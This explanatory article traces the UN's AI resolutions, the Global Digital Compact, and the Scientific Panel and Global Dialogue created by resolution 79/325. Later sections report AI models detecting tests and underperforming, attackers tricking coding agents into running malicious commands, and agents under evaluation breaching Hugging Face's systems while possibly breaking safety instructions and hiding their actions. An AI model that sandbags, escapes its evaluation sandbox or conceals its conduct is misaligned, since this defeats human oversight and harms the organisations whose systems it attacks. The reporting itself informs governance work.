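# UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 and the UN resolutions, reports and bodies on AI that followed it

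## What did the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 say?

United Nations General Assembly resolution 78/265, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", was the Assembly's first resolution on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States drafted it, and the Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024. China drafted a second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. It deals with capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI. By August 2025 member states had also agreed the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a wider text on digital policy, and resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue.

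### What a General Assembly resolution can and cannot do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. A resolution is the Assembly's formal decision, but on nearly every subject it is only a recommendation. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for delegates, states that Assembly resolutions do not legally bind member states. The exceptions concern the running of the organisation itself. Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists the regular budget, elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the admission or suspension of members. A state that ignores an Assembly resolution on AI therefore breaks no law. The Assembly can, however, settle wording that later negotiators use, and assign tasks to UN staff.

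One or more states submit a draft resolution, and others join as co-sponsors. The lead sponsor negotiates the wording with anyone who wants to take part, then introduces the draft to the Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, the Assembly can then adopt it by consensus or by a vote, and states may explain their positions. Sponsors usually try for consensus because a recommendation that no state opposed carries more authority.

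In practice, adoption without a vote means that the president asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the text and no state objects. A state that doesn't object may still dislike parts of the text. Mexico, for example, had not sponsored the AI resolution, and its delegate tried to explain her country's position after the president had moved on to the next agenda item. According to the official record of 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), the president refused to let her speak. She replied that Mexico had asked for the floor in time, and he answered that the request had come too late. The record therefore doesn't show whether she had planned to praise the text or express reservations.

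Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, said after the adoption that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal commentary from the American Society of International Law. Her remark overstates a real diplomatic result, which was that no state cared enough to force a vote.

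### Resolution 78/265

American diplomats discussed the text with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The printed draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is dated 11 March and lists 55 sponsors. Some reference pages, including IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, mistakenly give that date as the day of adoption, which was 21 March.

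The first 55 sponsors were a broader group than Washington's allies and included Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. China was not among them, and it was also missing from EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which the United States issued with 54 co-sponsors on 14 March. A week later, before the adoption, a UN official read out 68 more names, including China's. This brought the total to 123, but Russia never joined.

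*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* points out that the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The preamble, the unnumbered opening part of a resolution, defines the phrase. The definition covers AI systems "in the non-military domain" from pre-design to decommissioning. These systems should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and should respect human rights and international law, preserve privacy and serve sustainable development. The definition sets no thresholds, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular system passes or fails.

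The operative part, which has thirteen numbered paragraphs, contains the Assembly's requests. In UN drafting, "calls upon" is stronger than "encourages" or "invites", though none of them creates a duty.

Most of the material on safeguards is in paragraph 6, which has seventeen sub-paragraphs. The Assembly encourages states to support testing and risk assessment before an AI system goes into use. It also wants channels through which users and outsiders can report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents after release. It favours watermarks or labels for AI-generated content "where technically feasible and appropriate", and human review or some form of redress for people harmed by automated decisions. Other sub-paragraphs cover bias in datasets, copyright, personal data, the languages used to train large language models, and the effects of AI on jobs. The paragraph opens by deferring to each country's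 priorities and circumstances, so a government can accept all seventeen sub-paragraphs without changing its domestic policy.

Paragraph 5, on human rights, is firmer. It affirms that people have the same rights online as offline, and calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated without breaking international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This call is the closest either resolution comes to a prohibition, but the paragraph doesn't specify which kinds of system it covers or who would decide. The European Union's AI Act, which received its final approval two months later, bans specific practices, including social scoring.

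The Assembly urges states to share good practice on data and to cooperate so that trusted data can cross borders more easily. The rest of the operative part is largely about development, even though the title stresses safety. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly resolves to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". In paragraph 4, it calls on states to help developing countries with connectivity, technical expertise, access to data and computing power, and financing. It does not specify any amounts or the share each state should contribute.

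The resolution also creates no body or fund and sets no deadline. It does not ask anyone to report back to the Assembly. The closest it comes is a request that UN agencies report on "progress and challenges" in their work on AI, without specifying when or to whom. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* similarly concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but makes no rules and starts no process towards a treaty.

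The resolution was restrained partly because two other UN efforts were already under way. In the preamble, the Assembly looks forward to the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), an expert group that the UN Secretary-General had appointed. In paragraph 11, it looks forward to the Compact. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that her government meant the resolution to complement both, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

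Vice President Harris (2024) called the resolution "a historic step toward establishing clear international norms" in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*. That is a generous description of the text alone, because "norms" suggests expectations that somebody could hold a state to, and few of the paragraphs are specific enough for that.

### Resolution 78/311

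China submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) on 25 June 2024 with 28 sponsors, including China. Six days later, the Assembly adopted it without a vote, by which time it had more than 140 sponsors. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote in a report carried by China Daily (2024) that the adoption came "with over 140 countries saying yes", but that figure counts sponsors. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024), a commentary from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, gives the number as "over 27 developing countries", which matches the list on the June draft.

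The resolution has fifteen operative paragraphs, all aimed at narrowing the AI divide between countries. In the preamble, the Assembly notes with concern that this divide continues to widen, and holds that states should have "equal opportunities" to design and develop AI as well as to use it. The Assembly encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans and asks richer countries to share more of what they know. Paragraph 5 lists the forms this sharing could take: policy exchanges, technical assistance, training courses, voluntary joint research laboratories, and capacity-building centres. Other paragraphs ask UN agencies and international financial institutions to contribute within their existing mandates and resources.

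Like resolution 78/265, resolution 78/311 sets up no body or fund, but it adds a reporting duty. The Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026, on the challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to recommend ways to address them. He must do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", so he gets no new money for the work and can include the findings in another report.

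The resolution does not call for international frameworks and agreements on AI governance, or for robust frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks, although Correa writes that it does. The closest passage is a request for "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives" on capacity-building, and the resolution does not mention cyberattacks.

### The two texts compared

The American text aims to make AI systems safe and to spread their benefits. China's text, resolution 78/311, expands on the second aim. Its preamble repeats the American text's life-cycle definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" almost word for word, but its operative part contains nothing on testing before release, incident reports, watermarks or human oversight.

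Both resolutions address human rights, but 78/265 does so more strongly. China's text states that they "must be respected", calls for full respect for them in national AI plans, and has a long paragraph on removing barriers for women and girls, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and others. It does not repeat 78/265's call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It also drops the words "privacy preserving" from the definition it repeats, and does not mention privacy elsewhere. The omission may have suited China's government, which runs large surveillance systems, though privacy was also less relevant to a resolution about training and infrastructure.

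The Chinese resolution, 78/311, goes no further on technology transfer than the American one, 78/265, although developing countries have asked for it for decades and China presented itself as their advocate. Both resolutions attach the condition "on mutually agreed terms", and Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly in March that the United States understood those words "to mean a voluntary basis". If anything, the American text is more insistent, since in it the Assembly *calls upon* states to mobilise technology transfer "urgently", while in 78/311 it only *encourages* them to increase it.

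The fourth point is the business environment. Resolution 78/311 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) misquotes as "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". Correa counts the clause as part of a crucial element of 78/311, but the same four adjectives already appeared, in the same order, in paragraph 9 of the American resolution. China changed the wording around them. In March the Assembly recognised a need for collaboration, between companies and governments among others, to promote such an environment, whereas in July it called on "the international community" to provide one. That phrase includes governments, so China can cite the clause against another government's restrictions on trade or investment.

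### Rival bids or companion texts?

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used the clause this way on the day of adoption. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also told them that the two resolutions were complementary, described the American one as "more general", and thanked Washington for its "positive role" in the process.

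The United States co-sponsored the Chinese text, and China had signed up to the American one only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). Bloomberg still saw the July adoption as the latest round in a "tug of war" between the two powers, and thought the resolution mattered more for that rivalry than for its contents.

The wording supports Fu's account. In 78/311 the Assembly reaffirms 78/265 by name, adopts its key phrase and most of its definition, and repeats its opening commitment on digital divides. No paragraph in either resolution contradicts the other. Even where China wanted more, the text stayed within what the United States had already accepted. Fu said that China hoped to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but paragraph 12 gives the UN "a central and coordinating role in international development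 cooperation", which is a much older and less contested idea.

The sponsor lists look more like rivalry. All the members of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, were among the first sponsors of the American draft, and none was on China's first list. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both. Of the 28 first sponsors of China's draft, 15 had never sponsored the American one, including Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. The other 13 had, though nine of them, including China, joined only after the draft was in print. First lists are imperfect evidence, since they depend on which governments a sponsor approaches and how quickly they reply. Still, the two countries clearly began with different supporters, and each draft eventually had well over a hundred sponsors.

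Both governments also presented their resolutions as extensions of national policy. The American text used the vocabulary of a presidential order. Li (2024), *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, described 78/311 as embodying the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023. So the two governments competed over who would lead and who would get the credit, but hardly at all over what the Assembly should recommend. Because the resolutions were non-binding, neither government had to give up anything by endorsing the other's, and the adoption of 78/311 on 1 July did not make the Treasury's proposed rule any less lawful.

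### What China built on 78/311

China soon followed its resolution, 78/311, with a series of activities. In early September 2024 Shanghai hosted a forum on AI capacity-building, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI capacities were concentrated in "a handful of powerful companies" and even fewer countries, as Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024) reported. Later that month the Chinese government published an action plan on AI capacity-building. With Zambia, one of the four countries on both first lists, it hosted a meeting at the UN, archived as UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. In December the two countries started a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which the resolution had not called for. In UN usage, a group of friends is an informal group of states that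 support a common cause, and it has no powers.

Training courses and seminars like those China offers closely fit paragraph 5 of the resolution. It is harder to tell how much later UN activity resulted from 78/311, because other proposals made similar recommendations. In September 2024 the Advisory Body recommended a network to connect AI centres and a global fund for AI, according to UN remarks a week later. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building (A/79/966) responded to a request in the Compact, not the one in 78/311.

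By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to join a UN-supported worldwide network for AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). A nomination offers an institution's services but does not show how many people it has trained. The Global Fund for AI was still a proposal two years after the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, and Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it.

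## How did the UN get from resolutions to a scientific panel and a global dialogue?

Neither of the 2024 resolutions on AI created an institution. The Advisory Body, the expert group whose final report the Assembly had said it was awaiting, proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. States accepted both proposals in the Compact in September 2024, then spent most of the following year negotiating how the two bodies would work.

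### "Governing AI for Humanity"

Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive. Other members included academics from China and Russia, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. All members served in a personal capacity. They described their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in every detail.

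Its best-known finding is that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of a sample of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and of the G20, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Of the 118 countries, 48 are in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe.

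The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. Several came from groups that most countries cannot join, and the Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the Assembly's own two resolutions, all of which had near-universal support. The seven countries that took part in every initiative had to be the G7 members, because no other country could sign a G7 statement. The count still shows that few governments took part in the main initiatives outside the UN.

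The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. It wanted an independent scientific panel to publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year, where governments could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems. A network of training centres and a global fund would help poorer countries obtain expertise, data and computing power. The Advisory Body noted that none of the world's top hundred computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It also proposed a framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat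 to support the other proposals.

The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency, although its terms of reference had asked it to consider one. Its members said that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that were realistic within a year. They saw limits to the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, difficult to hide and dependent on specific materials, much of which states control, whereas the members expected weaponised AI to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide.

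However, the members left the question open. They suggested that governments might need a stronger institution if developers came close to building AI systems that nobody could control or contain, if somebody deployed systems that couldn't be traced to a responsible person, company or state, or if signs of "superintelligence" appeared. They also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, they might respond too late. In the meantime, they wanted the scientific panel to commission research on these thresholds and the dialogue to be used for sharing information on incidents. Their case for doing without an agency therefore depended partly on how much the two bodies could do.

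### What the Compact kept

The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. The idea for the Panel came from the Advisory Body, and Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel "the direct product" of that body's recommendation. But the Advisory Body's final report appeared only that month, after some eighteen months of negotiations on the Pact, too late to shape much of the text. Negotiators could draw on its interim report, which outlined the functions that new institutions might need.

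The adoption was in doubt until the last moment. Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) reported that Russia had proposed an amendment, which Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored. The amendment would have added a clause against intervention in matters of national sovereignty and prioritized talks between governments over the involvement of civil society and companies.

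The Republic of Congo, on behalf of Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment. The motion passed 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said Russia was distancing itself from the consensus on both texts. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the objections he singled out concerned disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in UN human rights work, not AI.

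In the Compact's section on AI, states decided to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue, but left the terms of both to later negotiation. They turned the Advisory Body's other five recommendations into weaker or more general commitments.

| Recommendation | In the Compact | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Accepted, terms to follow | Created by resolution 79/325 |
| Policy dialogue | Accepted, terms to follow | Created by 79/325, meeting once a year instead of twice |
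| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to cooperate | Not part of 79/325 |
| Capacity network | General commitments to partnerships and training | More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund | A request for a report on voluntary financing | Report published in July 2025; fund still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Data framework | A working group on data governance in general | Not part of 79/325 |
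| AI office | A UN office for digital technology in general | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The global fund shrank the most. Guterres responded to the request in the Compact with the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity and focused on the lowest, where computing power, data and skills are scarce and private investors expect poor returns. He estimated that a fund with $1 billion to $3 billion in initial commitments could move a group of these countries up one tier within two to four years.

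All the funding would be voluntary. Most would come from governments and foundations, but Guterres also suggested less common sources. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Bonds backed by donors' future payments could raise money early, and creditors could cancel debts in exchange for spending on AI capacity.

Guterres doubted that existing promises would be enough. For example, an African summit had resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing. Guterres likewise named no donor that had committed money to his own proposal.

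The UN's public tracker of the Compact's commitments covers this request on a page titled *Objective 5.9*. The page lists a single milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed. By that measure, the UN has fulfilled the request without creating a fund.

### Negotiating the details

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica as co-facilitators, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in the consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Co-facilitators chair the talks and write the drafts. Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica held the first consultation on 17 January 2025.

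The early drafts contained elaborate arrangements for choosing the scientists and overseeing their work. In March the co-facilitators proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a second committee of 40 advisers elected by the Assembly, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. After five rounds of discussion, the co-facilitators switched to a single panel of 40.

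CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explained that a separate appointment committee would choose the Panel's members, and a new subsidiary body of the Assembly, the "Plenary on AI", would discuss the Panel's work twice a year. Revision 2, published on 4 June, included neither body. It had a simpler appointment procedure, in which the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them.

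The table below compares revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* with the two later revisions and the final text.

| | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the Dialogues | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review | A separate Assembly resolution | A negotiated declaration | Common understandings |
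| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations by states | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Panel's updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
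| Review of both bodies | Mandatory | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Across the drafts, the rules on independence became stricter, while the political ambition rose and then fell. In the third revision, the co-facilitators proposed that states adopt a resolution on AI governance before the Assembly reviews the Compact in its 82nd session (September 2027 to September 2028). The proposal was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

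The United Nations' fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration, which states would still draw up through "intergovernmental negotiations" but which companies and civil society groups could also endorse. In the final text, states need only hold "consultations" to agree on common understandings, and outsiders can contribute views but no longer have a text to endorse. It does not specify what form the common understandings will take, so a government wary of new commitments can argue for a short, general list.

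Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) had hoped to finish in July. They placed revision 4, published on 17 July, under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a state objected before 1 p.m. the next day. Further changes followed, which suggests that at least one state objected. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August, came with a fifth revision from the start of August and a final draft.

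The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Yang had submitted the draft as President of the Assembly, so no country could claim the text as its own, as the United States and China had with theirs in 2024. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up on capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

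The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* also records that the United States demanded a vote that morning on an unrelated resolution and was the only country to oppose it. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, but asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members in February 2026.

### The terms of resolution 79/325

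UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out how the Panel and the Dialogue work in twelve numbered paragraphs.

Selection for the Panel begins with an open call, for which the Secretary-General publishes the criteria. Candidates must disclose financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people based on their expertise, and also considers gender, region, discipline and their countries' level of technological development. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Assembly appoints the members for three years.

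The list has exactly as many names as there are seats, so the Assembly doesn't choose among candidates. The disclosure rule doesn't specify which interests disqualify a candidate, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations.

The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Their main task is to write one summary report a year, and they can add thematic briefs if they consider them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could, for example, assess the evidence that a particular use of AI causes harm, but it could not tell governments to ban it. The Panel works from existing research and cannot demand data from companies.

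The Advisory Body had looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent, and the climate panel describes its own reports in similar terms. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they have no such right over the AI Panel's report. The AI Panel's co-chairs only "hear views" from states in the Assembly, up to twice a year. This protects the scientists from political editing, but it makes it easier for a government to disown a finding it dislikes.

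The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly placed the 2026 meeting next to the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the 2027 meeting next to a UN forum on science and technology for development. Each Dialogue includes a segment for senior government representatives and discussions that are also open to companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly listed seven themes:

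- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' AI capacity
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governing AI
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue's two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write their own summary of the meeting. States don't have to agree on its wording. The first text they must agree on is a set of common understandings on priorities for AI governance. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue lead the consultations on that text, and the Assembly didn't specify what happens if they fail.

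Neither body has its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily, including towards travel for participants from developing countries. An AI company could therefore help fund a panel that assesses the risks of its products. The resolution's only safeguard against undue influence is the requirement that donors' contributions be public.

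The Assembly "may" decide at the Compact's review whether the two bodies' terms of reference continue. It set no expiry date, so both bodies would apparently stay in place if it doesn't decide.

These terms are narrower than the Advisory Body's proposals. The Dialogue meets half as often, and the Assembly did not ask it to share information about AI incidents. The Panel does not have to produce quarterly digests or extra reports on new risks, although its members could use thematic briefs for either purpose. The Advisory Body had offered early warning in place of an agency, and that warning now depends largely on what the Panel's 40 part-time experts decide to write about.

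### What resolution 79/325 takes from 78/265

In the preamble of resolution 79/325, the Assembly recalls 78/265, 78/311 and three other resolutions. It also reuses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" as the first of the Dialogue's themes. The Dialogue's two stated aims are to close the digital divides, which was the opening commitment of 78/265, and to make progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

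The limit to non-military AI goes back to the definition in 78/265 too, but it became stricter as the new text was revised. Revision 2 mentioned it only as a feature of the Compact, and revision 3 stated that the resolution itself did not cover military AI. From revision 4 onwards, the limit also applied to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so a state can object if either takes up autonomous weapons.

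The wording of 78/265 reached 79/325 partly through the Compact, which had already adopted much of it. Other passages come from the Compact alone, including the theme of "robust human oversight", in that wording, and the list of open software, data and models. The term "common understandings" and the idea for the two institutions come from the Advisory Body. It wanted the policy dialogue to promote common understandings on how governments and companies put AI governance into practice, but under 79/325 states only have to agree on which areas of governance should take priority.

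## What have the Panel and the Dialogue done so far?

The Panel started work first. Guterres picked 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed all of them in a recorded vote. Their three-year terms began on 12 February 2026, and they first met in March. They come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that resolution 79/325 allows. The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

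### The preliminary report

The Panel had little time because it had to present its findings at the first Dialogue in early July. The members finished their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Since their task is to assess existing research, the members drew on more than 380 works, including the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. Like the Advisory Body, they described their report as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in every detail.

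The Panel's central warning, stated on the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven domains.

| Domain | Main conclusion | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Capabilities are growing faster than the means of testing them | The top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 |
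| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task help where local services can support them | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, within an existing care network |
| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills and data, and nobody yet knows who will receive them | Young US workers in exposed jobs lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect |
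| Security, systems and environment | AI agents give attackers new tools and new targets | Attackers tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | The design of a system matters more than any single output | Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Most languages and cultures are poorly served, and children face greater risks | People speak over 7,000 languages, but developers optimise models for only a small fraction |
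| Management, governance and reliability | Governance tools are fragmented | There are over 40 types, and few measure real-world effects |

According to the most widely quoted figure, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. AI agents are systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. Doubling every seven months means that task length grows a little more than threefold in a year, while doubling every four months means it grows eightfold. The Panel reproduces a chart in which the doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. The measure covers only software and research tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is improving as quickly at work that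 is harder to break into tasks and check.

Other figures show who controls the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91% of these models. The Panel concludes that the AI divide is about more than access. A country that rents foreign models and cloud services can use AI but still have little influence over its safeguards or how well it works in local languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

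The evidence on benefits is mixed. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a tutoring system that gave hints and guided them through each step. Compared with students who had no AI, those using the chatbot did 48% better in practice and those using the tutoring system did 127% better. But when researchers tested the students later, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had no AI. The tutoring system reduced this harm, a difference that a government would miss if it counted only how many schools had AI.

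### Acting before the evidence is clear

The Panel centres its account of policymaking on an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but AI develops so quickly that by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report had already used the term, and the Panel adds a detailed explanation of why the evidence arrives late.

Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests. Others score so close to 100% that the tests can no longer show which model is more capable. Models can also detect tests, and may then perform below their actual ability. Agents are even harder to test, because their behaviour depends on the tools they use and the other agents they interact with.

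The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It describes tests in realistic settings, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. It also writes that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This is hard to reconcile with its list of evidence gaps, where it says the evidence that these instruments work is thin. The list also includes AI's effect on jobs and how much AI could help non-state groups make biological weapons.

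Resolution 79/325 bars the Panel from prescribing policy, but in places the Panel comes close to doing so. In a passage on chatbots, it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It also argues against banning all use of generative AI by minors, and says the most urgent change in governance is a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. Guterres, who was under no such restriction, told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

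The short timetable may explain some careless figures. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy the starting year is 1940 and the figure applies only to the United States. The Panel also states that some 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, although earlier it makes a similar claim only about deepfake pornography. Neither slip affects the main conclusions, but diplomats are likely to quote the report from its summary. The UN has published the summary in all six of its official languages, and the full report in English and French.

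### The brief on loss of control

In July the Panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among possible subjects for shorter briefs. But its first thematic brief was about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Panel published the brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly.

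The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two interpretations of the incident. The more immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not improving as fast as capabilities. The more serious one is that developers' current training methods can leave agents with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

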